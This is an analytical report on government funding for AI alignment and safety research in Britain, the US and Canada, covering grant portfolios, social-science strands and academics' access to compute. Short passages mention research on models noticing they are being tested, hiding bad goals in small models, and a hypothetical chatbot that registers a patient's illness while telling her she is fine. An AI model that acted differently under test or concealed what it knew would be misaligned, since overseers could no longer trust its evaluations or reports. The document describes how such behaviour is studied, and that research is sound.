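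Applicants came from 42 countries, and the UK government said the 60 winning projects came from eight. In its call notice, AISI had welcomed people "just beginning to explore" the subject, but the published figures don't show how many newcomers won.

AISI and the winners' institutions have publicly described several of the projects. The table classifies six of these by main approach, based on those descriptions rather than the researchers' departments.

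| Lead researchers or institution | Subject | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT) | Rules and incentives for AI systems | Economics |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Making training more predictable | Physics and optimisation |
| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | How training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Mathematical modelling |
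| John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari (Stanford) | What data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Statistics |
| LawZero | An AI system designed to be safe | Machine learning |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Whether models notice that they are being tested | Machine learning |

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes the Van Roy and Duchi projects, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes the research on testing. The Canadian AI institute Amii (2026) reports two more awards, to Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, for work on trustworthy and secure AI. A Canadian research programme within the coalition funds both awards.

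Four of the six projects in the table rely mainly on methods from outside machine learning, but this is a poor guide to the other 54. AISI picked three of the six to illustrate the range of its portfolio, and the other three are included because their institutions publicised them. None of the six is mainly cognitive science, although AISI names that among the fields it funded.

#### Economists and the rules of the game

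The grant to Bergemann and Morris matches the call more closely than any other award. AISI's question about mechanism design cited the two economists' 2005 paper on robust mechanisms, and they then won a grant to apply such ideas to AI. In this case, describing a problem in a field's own terms attracted two of that field's leading figures.

They and their colleagues plan to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates. They will also study "memory design". A developer can erase an AI agent's memory of a test so that the agent can't use it to recognise the next one, whereas an employer can't make a worker forget a surprise inspection. Economists have good tools for analysing who should know what, but they have rarely been able to assume that a participant can be made to forget.

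Their models will probably describe an AI system as an agent with stable preferences that responds sensibly to incentives. Real systems may not behave that way, so a rule that works in theory could fail in practice. Irving defends such simplifications, arguing that other sciences make progress this way, as long as someone later checks the results on real systems.

#### Physicists and predictable training

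Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, and Ganguli are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training to reduce its errors. A standard optimiser is a little like a ball rolling through hills with friction until it stops in a valley. Many valleys may give equally good training scores, and nobody can easily predict which one the ball will end up in.

Silverstein and Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, which behaves more like a ball that keeps moving because there is no friction. A known formula gives the probability of finding the ball in each region. Silverstein and Ganguli will test the method at a meaningful scale and see whether changing the attention blocks of transformers, the design behind most language models, makes it faster. They then hope to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

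That last step is the difficult one, because a formula for where training is likely to end up doesn't show which of those end points are aligned models. Researchers would still need a way to distinguish the aligned models from the others, which is a question for the rest of the portfolio.

#### LawZero and Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. It tracks where information on the web comes from and how far to trust it, so that it can separate facts from opinions and is less likely to pick up bad habits from human writing. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should assess claims without pursuing goals of its own. The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning.

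Bengio is one of the most cited researchers in machine learning, and AISI had already named Scientist AI in its agenda as an existing project on honesty, so this grant supports an established alignment effort and does little to bring in a new discipline. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. According to AISI, expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, but the overlap is at least as close as the one between Zico Kolter and OpenAI.

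### The second round

The government had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but it hadn't opened by early December. By August, AISI had changed the project's site to call a similar programme unlikely that year. AISI gives no reason there, but departures from its alignment team may have played a part.

Losing a funding round matters more for this programme than for an ordinary grant scheme. AISI's method is iterative, since solving a problem should lead to a better safety case sketch and then to new problems for other specialists. Researchers who move into alignment from economics or physics also need the prospect of a second grant, because their own fields may not reward the work. The ELLIS Institute's grant lasts two years, so its five full-time researchers will need other funding by about 2028.

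## The view that safety is partly a social question

The Alignment Project sought economists and cognitive scientists but not lawyers, sociologists or political scientists. Those researchers had a better chance of funding from two smaller British schemes, AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants and the sociotechnical strand of ARIA's Safeguarded AI. Both schemes are based on the view that engineers can't make AI safe on their own, because part of the problem lies with the people who set the requirements, use the systems and act on the evidence.

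### The case for paying social scientists

In ARIA's original design, a certificate proves that a grid controller keeps the chance of a blackout below some limit. Mathematics alone cannot determine that limit. A hospital and a steelworks may want very different limits, and a stricter one makes electricity more expensive for both. ARIA hopes that its specifications will come close to what the people affected "would endorse on reflection", and it takes economists, political scientists and psychologists to find out what that is.

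Harm also depends on how people use a system. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The software had misclassified her, but the US National Transportation Safety Board named the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. Better software might have saved her, and so might better knowledge of how long people can monitor a machine that rarely needs intervention. A system can also do damage while working as intended. The literature review in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *An end to end view of AI safety* gives the example of rebound effects, in which self-driving cars make travel so easy that people travel more and cancel out the environmental benefit.

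Finally, a proof or test achieves little unless somebody can act on it. Suppose a supplier shows a regulator a proof that its grid controller is safe. The regulator needs to know that the proof applies to the controller the supplier installed, and needs the power to reject a controller that fails. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AISI can test a frontier model but can't require changes or block a release.

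The argument about limits is the hardest to dismiss, because even a purely technical programme has to choose a numerical limit. The Tempe crash could equally support the case for better engineering, and AISI's lack of power could support the case for legislation rather than research grants.

### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the scheme in October 2024 to study risks that depend on more than the model. Its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses AI-generated misinformation to illustrate the scope. The scheme covered research on ways for people to trust legitimate content even when AI output is unreliable, but not on training a model to be more factual. AISI wanted research on the next two to five years and was less interested in highly advanced AI, which is the Alignment Project's main concern.

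The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) two partner funders, which led the review, specialise in engineering and business innovation. The Economic and Social Research Council, Britain's main public funder of social science, was not a partner. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed those, and AISI made the final choice.

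The table sorts the 20 winners by their titles, their leaders and AISI's short descriptions. Several could go in a different row.

| Main approach | Awards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and engineering | 8 | AI agents that operate computers; confidential processing of private data; agents in telecoms networks |
| Mixed, or based in a profession such as law or medicine | 7 | AI in judicial decisions; privacy and smart wearables; AI in high-hazard industries |
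| Social science | 5 | Disinformation in a crisis; AI risk training for union members; learning from AI incidents |

AISI has not published the size of each award. If it divided the £4m first phase equally, each project received the £200,000 maximum and social science projects received £1m, or a quarter of the total. Including every mixed project would raise the share to 60%. None of the 20 projects in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was mainly social science, so AISI's call brought in a different mix of researchers, even though engineering councils ran the review.

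#### Disinformation after the Southport murders

One grant went to the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. *Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes the project as a study of AI-enabled "information threats" during security incidents. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports that the researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed 25 experts and simulated an incident. They found at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which such threats played a part.

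The first case was in Southport, where a 17-year-old murdered three girls in July 2024 and riots followed across the country. A website called Channel3Now was the first to publish a false name for the suspect. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that the site's owners had set it up through a service that offers AI-written content to people who want a passive income. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) adds that a parliamentary inquiry said the lack of facts about the suspect had left room for misinformation. Better training of the model would not have changed the advertising income or the lack of facts.

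The researchers therefore addressed most of their recommendations to institutions. They want the government to agree in advance on indicators and thresholds for when an AI information threat needs a response. They want the communications regulator, Ofcom, to examine the advertising money behind such sites. They also want chatbots to display a warning when a user asks about an unfolding incident.

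The list of 15 crises shows that AI-generated material circulated, but not how much it changed what people did. Rumours might well have started the Southport riots without any AI. One of the more precise figures is that fake accounts produced 40% of the speculation that the driver who hit crowds at Liverpool football club's 2025 victory parade was an immigrant or asylum seeker, but this is weak evidence of how many people believed it. Some of the failures were also in the models. X's chatbot, Grok, confirmed a deepfake of the Bondi Beach attack as genuine, and its developer could train it to admit uncertainty.

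#### Machines that face hard choices

The University of Oxford's project, led by Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, is much closer to alignment. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. For example, a patient might have to choose between a treatment that offers a longer life and one that offers a more comfortable life. If the two were equal, adding one day of life to the first would make it the better choice. It usually doesn't, so the options must be related in some other way.

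An AI system that scores each option and picks the highest can't represent a hard choice, because two scores are either equal or different, and any small improvement to one option breaks a tie. Chang proposes that a machine should recognise a hard choice, stop and wait for a person.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) disputes the proposal, arguing that people have long let ordinary software make decisions for them, though it can't recognise hard choices either, and that keeping a person involved often defeats the purpose of automation. The second point is strong for a system that makes thousands of small decisions an hour, but it matters less for the patient, who would presumably want to be asked.

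#### AI in local councils

The University of Cambridge's *Advancing ethically informed socio-technical safety of AI systems in the public sector* describes a third project, shared with Anglia Ruskin University, on how British councils turn ethical principles into practical safeguards. Team member Viviana Bastidas Melo also leads a project on AI in housing with two councils near Cambridge. The University of Cambridge says the housing project should produce a blueprint that other public bodies can use.

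AISI planned to use the results of all 20 projects to choose larger grants in a second phase. Its grants page lists only the first phase.

### ARIA's sociotechnical strand

ARIA issued its TA1.4 call in October 2024. It asked for teams with "strong expertise in the economic, social, legal and political sciences" and offered £3.4m, about 6% of Safeguarded AI's £59m, for up to 18 months of work. ARIA planned another £1m for a later study of the technology's effects on society, which would bring the share to about 7.5%.

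ARIA chose six teams, the most the call allowed. The last column of the table shows which of three questions in ARIA's 2026 thesis is closest to each team's project, judging by the project's title.

| Lead | Subject | Nearest question |
|---|---|---|
| Markus Brill, University of Warwick | Combining people's safety preferences | Preferences |
| Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation | Public deliberation about specifications | Preferences |
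| Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute | Better formal models of society | Preferences |
| Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham, and Yang Zhang, CISPA | Checking safety without revealing private data | Trust in proofs |
| Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI | AI that follows the law | Accountability |
| Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations | Governing organisations that develop advanced AI | Accountability |

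The Birmingham team's subject is closer to cryptography than to social science, and Giacobbe also leads one of the programme's theory projects. Without that team, and assuming equal awards, the social-science share falls to just under 5%.

The question about trust arises when one organisation gives a proof to another. A grid operator may be unwilling to give a regulator its full network model, because the model would show an attacker where the grid is weakest. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, the operator could use one to show that its certificate passes the checker while keeping the model secret. The regulator would still need evidence that the secret model describes the real grid. ARIA also says that adapting existing methods to problems of this size needs more research.

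On accountability, ARIA asks who can audit a verified system, challenge its decisions and share in its benefits. The call also sought decision-making rules that a research organisation could write into its bylaws. The obvious user was the non-profit that would have run the cancelled machine learning team, and social scientists could have offered to stress-test its governance. Other AI developers could still adopt the rules voluntarily.

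### Three ways to set one limit

The question about preferences is the most mathematical of the three. In a hypothetical example, a power grid currently has a 9% chance of a major blackout each year, and an AI controller could reduce that risk at a cost. Hospitals want the limit set at 1%, households would accept 2%, and factories, which pay the largest bills, would accept 6%.

The average of the three is 3%. A majority vote gives 2%, because two of the three groups prefer it whichever other limit it is compared with. Households and factories prefer it to 1%, and hospitals and households prefer it to anything higher.

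A bargaining rule also considers what happens if the groups fail to agree. The best-known one, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the groups' gains from a deal and picks the limit with the largest product. Assume that without a deal the risk stays at 9%, and that each group measures its loss by the distance from its preferred limit. Factories are 3 points from their preference today. With a limit of x%, where x is between 2 and 6, they would be 6 − x points away, which is a gain of x − 3. Hospitals and households would each gain 9 − x. The rule therefore maximises:

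(9 − x) × (9 − x) × (x − 3)

This is 25 at a limit of 4%, 32 at 5% and 27 at 6%. The maximum is at 5%.

The choice of rule can determine whether a controller goes into service. Safeguarded AI's earlier grid example limited the chance of causing a blackout to 1 in 10,000 per day. A controller that only just met that limit would have about a 3.6% chance of causing a blackout in a year.

| Rule | Annual limit | Does that controller pass? |
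|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2% | No |
| Average | 3% | No |
| Nash bargaining | 5% | Yes |

Each rule has a weakness. With an average, a group can gain by exaggerating. If factories claimed to accept 15%, the average would rise to 6%, the limit they want. Exaggerating wouldn't help them in the vote, but the 2% limit is further from their preference than today's risk is, so they might refuse to pay for the controller. Bargaining keeps every group in the deal, but does so by favouring whoever has least to gain from it. If today's risk were 12%, factories would have more to gain and the bargaining limit would fall to 4%.

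None of the rules accounts for why hospitals want 1%, which is that patients may die. Discussion could reveal that reason and might also change the preferences, for instance if the others offered to buy the hospitals more generators. Public deliberation is attractive for these reasons, and ARIA wants to combine it with bargaining methods that work when people's preferences are only partly known.

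A single limit also doesn't show how bad each failure is. Nuclear and aviation regulators often use a risk curve, which shows how often accidents may kill at least one person, at least ten, at least a hundred and so on. ARIA asked applicants how to find out what curve a society would accept for AI.

### Other public programmes

In 2023 NSF and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave $20m to TRAILS, an institute led by the University of Maryland in which computer scientists work with social scientists, legal scholars and public policy specialists. This single institute received nearly four times the funding of the first phase of the Systemic AI Safety Grants.

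Responsible AI UK, which Britain's research councils fund, put £1.8m into its first round of "Impact Acceleration" projects. East Midlands Business Link's *Nottingham academics receive funding to help make AI safe to use* names generative AI in teaching as one of the topics. One project brings together researchers at Nottingham, Oxford and Warwick, including some from Nottingham's Mixed Reality Lab.

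Germany's research ministry has gone further towards the risks that alignment researchers worry about by funding a project on the "systemic and existential risks" of AI. The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis commissioned *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) for this project. Technology assessment studies a technology's likely effects on society, usually to advise governments.

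All three programmes mix disciplines within projects, so their budgets don't yield a separate figure for social science.

### Objections

Much of this research isn't about alignment, because the harms it addresses can occur even when AI does what its users ask. After the Southport killings, for example, people used AI to make songs urging listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer, and the software complied. The AI Safety Institute's guidance for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), also distinguishes systemic safety from model safety and presents the two as complementary. ARIA's strand has a better claim to be called alignment, because a developer can't make a grid controller act as intended until somebody has settled whose intentions count. It seems fair to count the projects on preferences and hard choices as alignment, and to judge the work on disinformation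 or council services as another kind of safety research.

A harder complaint is that nobody can check the results. AISI's main success criteria for its first phase were to identify promising directions for larger grants and to form a "shared understanding" of the subject. Researchers could meet both criteria without discovering anything. ARIA's list of acceptable outputs includes "crystallised philosophical or strategic insights", which are no easier to check.

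But social scientists can run experiments, as the psychologists in DARPA's Explainable AI programme did. Stockwell describes a test of DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories, on 2,000 people who believed in at least one. Their confidence in the theories fell by 20%, and some of the reductions lasted two months. Researchers could test the Turing researchers' proposed chatbot warning in a similar way, by showing it to half the users and comparing how many in each half believe a false report. Brill's field, social choice, produces theorems that anyone with the training can check. The complaint is fair when a funding call doesn't ask for such evidence, and AISI's first phase largely didn't.

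Critics could also say that the social scientists are there to make a technical programme look responsible. ARIA's decisions give this criticism some support. It spent about a twentieth of the budget on these teams, dropped the organisation that some of them might have helped to govern, and left the study of social effects until near the end. It expected to open the funding call for that study around late 2026, but its funding page offers money only for cybersecurity.

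*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes a related criticism of AISI, arguing that the institute removed the concerns of civil society from its scope when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. AISI announced the grants under its new name, and they included the training for union members. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, though the missing second phase is evidence for a weaker one.

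The work could still matter despite its small share of the budget. Six teams of lawyers and economists cost less than a set of software tools, and choosing a limit may take far less labour than proving that a system meets it. ARIA said it would judge these projects by whether they shape the design and use of its systems. The projects will pass that test if an operator starts using a verified controller with a limit that the people on its grid helped to choose.

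## The view that public money should go where limited compute matters least

Economists and complexity theorists can do most of their alignment research on a laptop. A university team that wants to train a frontier model, or examine one from the inside, needs resources that universities lack. AI companies can already run the largest experiments, so a public grant may achieve more when it funds a small team that needs little computing power ("compute"). This is a reason to fund theory and social science even if those fields don't have the best ideas.

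### Comparative advantage

This is an argument from comparative advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's safety team could produce either ten useful experiments or four useful pieces of theory a year, and a university team either one experiment or two pieces of theory. The company is better at both. But it gives up 2.5 experiments for each piece of theory, while the university gives up only half of one, so together they achieve more if the university does the theory. This holds even if the academics are worse theorists than the company's staff, as long as they are less far behind in theory than in experiments.

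The argument also depends on companies running the experiments that matter to the public and publishing the results. Geoffrey Irving used to think that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, because they had the models and the scale. In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote in 2026 as he prepared to leave the institute, he calls this "a bad take". He still thinks companies are the easiest place for work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. But he says their safety teams try a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and may be missing the ones that work. If he is right, academics have good reason not to copy the companies, but governments can't assume that the companies will run all the experiments that are needed.

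### The gap in computing power

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. The typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, for days at a time. Most respondents (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't spread one job over several machines. The team recruited people through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, which may have attracted researchers who were unhappy with their hardware.

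Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, analysed about 5,900 papers from eight leading conferences and surveyed 229 first authors. They found that the median paper used four GPUs, the same number as in the smaller study. That figure is probably a little low, because only about one paper in six stated a number, and nearly half of the authors whose papers could be checked said they had used more than they reported.

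Universities do own bigger machines. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, a shared campus or regional cluster typically has a few hundred GPUs, and researchers often wait a long time to use it.

Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI found none from universities. It also reports that the computation used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. If that pace has held, a leading model in 2026 took about five times as much computation as its 2025 equivalent, and a university that doubled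 its cluster every year would still be falling behind.

### What a fifth of a grant buys

Suppose an Alignment Project team with a £1m grant spends a fifth of it on cloud computing, which UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* allows. At the exchange rate when the project launched, £200,000 was about $267,000. Khandelwal and colleagues found that reserving eight A100 chips, a common research GPU, from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so:

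$650,000 ÷ (8 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.86 per chip-hour

$267,000 ÷ $1.86 ≈ 144,000 chip-hours

This is enough to run 16 chips for a year, or a company's cluster of 100,000 chips for less than an hour and a half.

The first three rows of the table use Khandelwal and colleagues' timings for training language models from scratch on eight A100s. The fourth is based on the assumption that adjusting an existing model takes eight chips one day. The last uses the rule of thumb that training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of text.

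| Experiment | Chip-hours each | How many the team could afford |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 1bn parameters | 1,700 | 83 |
| Train a model with 2.8bn parameters | 6,700 | 21 |
| Train a model with 6.9bn parameters | 14,800 | 9 |
| Fine-tune an existing model | 190 | About 750 |
| Train a model with 69bn parameters on ten times as much text | 1.5m | A tenth of one |

A publicly funded team with limited compute could retrain a small medical chatbot hundreds of times, varying how much weight the training gives to users' ratings, to find out when the chatbot starts reassuring people who are seriously ill. It could also hide bad goals in dozens of small models and test whether another team can remove them. But it could not find out whether the same things happen when frontier models are trained.

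The price is low, because a team on a two-year grant can't commit to a five-year rental. If a shorter rental cost twice as much, every number in the last column would halve. Buying would be cheaper, since a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 in 2024, but UK AISI's rules excluded capital spending on equipment for long-term use. Newer chips, though, do more work per hour.

The same £200,000 would pay for about two years of a researcher who costs £80,000 a year plus the 20% for overheads that UK AISI allows without further paperwork. A team of theorists that spent the whole £1m on people would therefore get about ten years of work, compared with eight for the experimenters. The extra two years are useful but too few to settle which discipline to fund. The argument depends much more on whether the experimenters' eight years would produce anything that a company couldn't have found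 out faster.

### Public computers

Governments also give researchers computing time directly. Britain's most powerful public machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, invites any UK-based researcher to apply for up to 10,000 chip-hours, to use within three months (*Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). Isambard's chips are faster than A100s, so this should be enough to train the 6.9bn-parameter model once.

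The UK government's *AI open access call* offered much more in 2026, with awards of 50,000 to 1.4m chip-hours. The largest award would probably cover even the 69bn-parameter model in the table. The total was 8m chip-hours, about a sixth of what the machine can deliver in a year. However, the government prioritised fields such as fusion, materials and medical research. An alignment team might have qualified under "AI for scientific discovery", which included new algorithms, but the call did not mention alignment.

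In the US, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* recommends it for jobs that need hundreds of high-end chips and for getting credits to query models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35m for an operations centre that will turn the pilot into a permanent service.

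These facilities narrow the gap but are hard to combine with a grant. The British schemes provide no money for salaries, and officials choose partly at random among applications of similar quality, so a team may win a grant without getting computer access, or the reverse. Allen and Taufer also found that the most research-intensive universities supplied about 71% of the users of America's national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, so free access has mostly helped institutions that were already well equipped.

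### Access to the models

Academics couldn't answer some research questions even with unlimited chips. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps secret its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and any unreleased versions. The table shows what each of these would reveal about a frontier company's medical chatbot.

| What outsiders lack | A question they can't answer | Would more chips help? |
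|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Does a training method that makes a small chatbot honest also work at frontier scale? | Yes |
| Weights | Does the chatbot internally register that a patient is seriously ill while telling her she is fine? | No |
| Training data | Did it pick up the habit from users' ratings or from text on the web? | No |
| Internal versions | When in training did the habit appear, and did later safety training remove it or hide it? | No |

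AISI has had this problem itself. It advertises substantial computing resources and priority access to top models, but City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that a lack of direct access to weights and training data had limited the institute's tests of models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Credits for querying a closed model don't solve this either, because the researcher sees only the answers. A government can buy chips, but it has to negotiate for access or require it by law. AI Forge tries negotiation, by linking universities with companies.

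Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a partial answer. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models, but researchers can examine their internals, retrain them and deliberately give them faults. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others.

Their figures also suggest that a shortage of chips has not stopped academics from doing experimental work. In the full sample, 4,851 papers had senior authors at universities and 1,425 had senior authors in industry. Only about 13% of papers concerned pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model and the only stage where researchers used significantly more GPUs. Most of the other papers adapted an existing model or studied how it behaves in use.

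Model size is still an obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The largest A100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a researcher would need 13 of them just to load the model. The typical academic has four, which would hold less than a third of it. To address this, NSF gave Northeastern University $9m in 2024 for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs large open-weight models on shared hardware and lets researchers inspect and alter the models' internal calculations remotely.

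Developers who publish weights often don't release the training data or intermediate versions, so the last two rows of the table remain a problem. Also, if a dangerous behaviour first appears in the most capable closed model, outsiders may have to wait months for an open model that shows it. That would be too late for deciding whether to release the closed model, but the delay matters much less for a two-year research project.

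It is unclear whether more hardware makes academic research better. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more-cited papers, though the number of GPUs alone made only a modest difference. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of 13,921 papers on language processing, reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Its main statistical analysis covers only the 38.5% of papers that reported both the type and number of their GPUs. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer.

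### Whether funders reason this way

Government funders have publicly justified theory research on grounds other than universities' lack of chips. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the part of its agenda written for complexity theorists, argues that a high degree of assurance will require formal guarantees as well as experiments. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a post on a forum for users of the proof language Lean, Irving (2025) didn't mention compute but said that a core theme of the Alignment Project was to get more experts in theory and software verification working on safety.

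*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, the write-up of Irving's keynote, comes closer, describing part of the project's purpose as testing academic ideas in AI labs. This division of labour resembles the one comparative advantage recommends, but Lau and colleagues say they recruit from other fields because people have tried so few approaches. ARIA cancelled its search for a machine learning team because it expected many of the capabilities the team would have worked on to arrive soon anyway, which is an argument about duplication, not academics' hardware. A shortage of compute may have influenced any of these decisions, but that is an inference.

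The Alignment Project also did much to make experiments possible. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) promised up to £5m in Amazon Web Services cloud credits for experiments "beyond typical academic reach", a large commitment for a project that had a little over £15m at the time. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* said grantees could use credits to train models and scale up their experiments. When an applicant asked whether the funders preferred theory or experiments, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) answered, "No preference; both are viable."

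If the project divided the full £5m equally among its 60 grantees, each would get about £83,000, or 60,000 chip-hours at the price used above. UK AISI has not published the actual allocations, and the theorists presumably need less than the experimenters. Some theorists do need chips, though. Silverstein and Ganguli's method for predictable training comes from physics, but they have to train modern models to establish whether it works on them.

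The comparative-advantage argument therefore favours research that needs little compute, and much of that isn't theory. A psychologist who tests how people judge a debate needs participants and a modest number of model outputs. A machine learning researcher who fine-tunes an open-weight model may need eight chips for a day. A government that followed the argument strictly would not fund frontier-scale training or work on questions that only a company's own staff can investigate. It would have no reason to avoid the rest of empirical machine learning, which includes most of what academics in that field already do.

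## The view that safety grants should build national research capacity

Governments use grants partly to change what their universities can do, whereas the comparative-advantage argument is about how best to use universities as they are. On the capacity-building view, a safety grant should add to national research capacity, meaning the trained people, institutions and equipment that let a country do research in a field. A company that pays for a study mainly wants the findings, but a public funder also has to think about who will be available for the next study. The public funder therefore has reason to spread grants over many universities, pay for students and build on subjects in which the country is already strong.

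The goal of building national research capacity could explain why governments have funded alignment research in so many disciplines. But it may not, because training another machine learning researcher adds to a country's capacity just as training a psychologist does.

### What the law asks of funders

In the law that founded NSF, the U.S. Congress (1950) made it an objective to strengthen research throughout the country and "to avoid undue concentration" of it. Congress has since extended this objective to engineering. The current *National Science Foundation Act of 1950* also directs NSF to support the mathematical, physical, medical, biological and social sciences, among others. NSF as a whole must therefore fund social science, but these clauses do not require any single programme to do so.

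NSF wrote the national part of this mandate into the rules of its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. It accepted proposals only from American universities, community colleges and research non-profits. A university that wanted to spend grant money at an overseas campus had to explain why it couldn't do the work in the United States. Each researcher could join only one proposal per deadline and play a leading part in at most two awards. Universities also couldn't volunteer their own money towards a project, so rich ones couldn't use it to strengthen their bids.

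NSF also said it wanted to create a community of researchers who would work together on designing and reasoning about safe systems. Every proposal needed a "Broader Impacts" section on the project's benefits to society beyond its findings. Applicants commonly use this section to describe how they will train students.

UKRI's mandate in Britain is broader, because the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, which created it, allows it to support research in science, technology, the humanities and "new ideas". UKRI joined the coalition behind the Alignment Project, and the head of its engineering council said the partnership would strengthen "the coherence of our national AI ecosystem". In the same announcement, the UK government promised to cement Britain's position as a world leader in AI, but also called the growth of alignment research "a shared international responsibility". Ministers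 evidently thought that a fund open to foreigners could serve a national purpose.

### Canada's programme

Canada has built a safety programme around capacity more openly than either country. Its government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50m. According to the Government of Canada (2025), the National Research Council leads the institute's government-directed projects, while the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds those that researchers propose. CIFAR, a charity, also runs the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are research appointments connected with national AI institutes in Edmonton, Montréal and Toronto.

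The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database records a C$27m agreement with CIFAR for this work, which runs until March 2029. The expected results include better skills and infrastructure and the "development and retention of highly-qualified personnel", as well as scientific knowledge. CIFAR lists building "capacity and a community of researchers" among the programme's aims.

By March 2026 CIFAR had announced 24 awards.

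| Announced | Scheme | Awards | Size of each | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst grants | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | Mostly computer science |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | Computer science, with law in one network |
| February 2026 | Canadian part of the Alignment Project | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, perhaps two | Statistics, game theory, physics |
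| March 2026 | Sociotechnical Catalyst projects | 8 | Up to C$70,000 a year for two years | Economics, psychology, political science, sociology, Indigenous governance |

These awards add up to about C$4m, so CIFAR still had most of the C$27m to spend.

The first ten grants each support up to two postdoctoral researchers, and CIFAR wants these researchers to form a community of early-career specialists. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, describes projects on subjects including misinformation, attacks on language models and self-driving chemistry laboratories. Gillian Hadfield's project draws most on fields outside computer science. She uses ideas from economics, cultural evolution, cognitive science and political science to study how AI agents could reason about social norms through debate.

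The two Solution Networks are larger and more practical. As Brooks reported in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (2025), one network is building a free tool to help courts spot fake evidence. The other is studying why language models mistake Nigerian Pidgin for offensive speech. Three of its six members work at Nigerian universities, and Canada's International Development Research Centre shares the cost. Even a national programme can therefore pay for expertise abroad when a project needs it.

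Canada also contributed C$1m to the Alignment Project, but CIFAR advertised the money specifically for Canadian research. Brooks (2026) describes the four winners in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, and their work shows what other disciplines can offer. Bei Jiang, a statistician, studies failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a tester would need about three million random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Statisticians have standard tools for estimating how often such rare events occur, and Jiang wants to adapt them to language models. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist, plans to train models on simulated particle-physics data. Because he knows exactly what produced the data, he can check whether a model has learned the underlying pattern or only something that resembles it.

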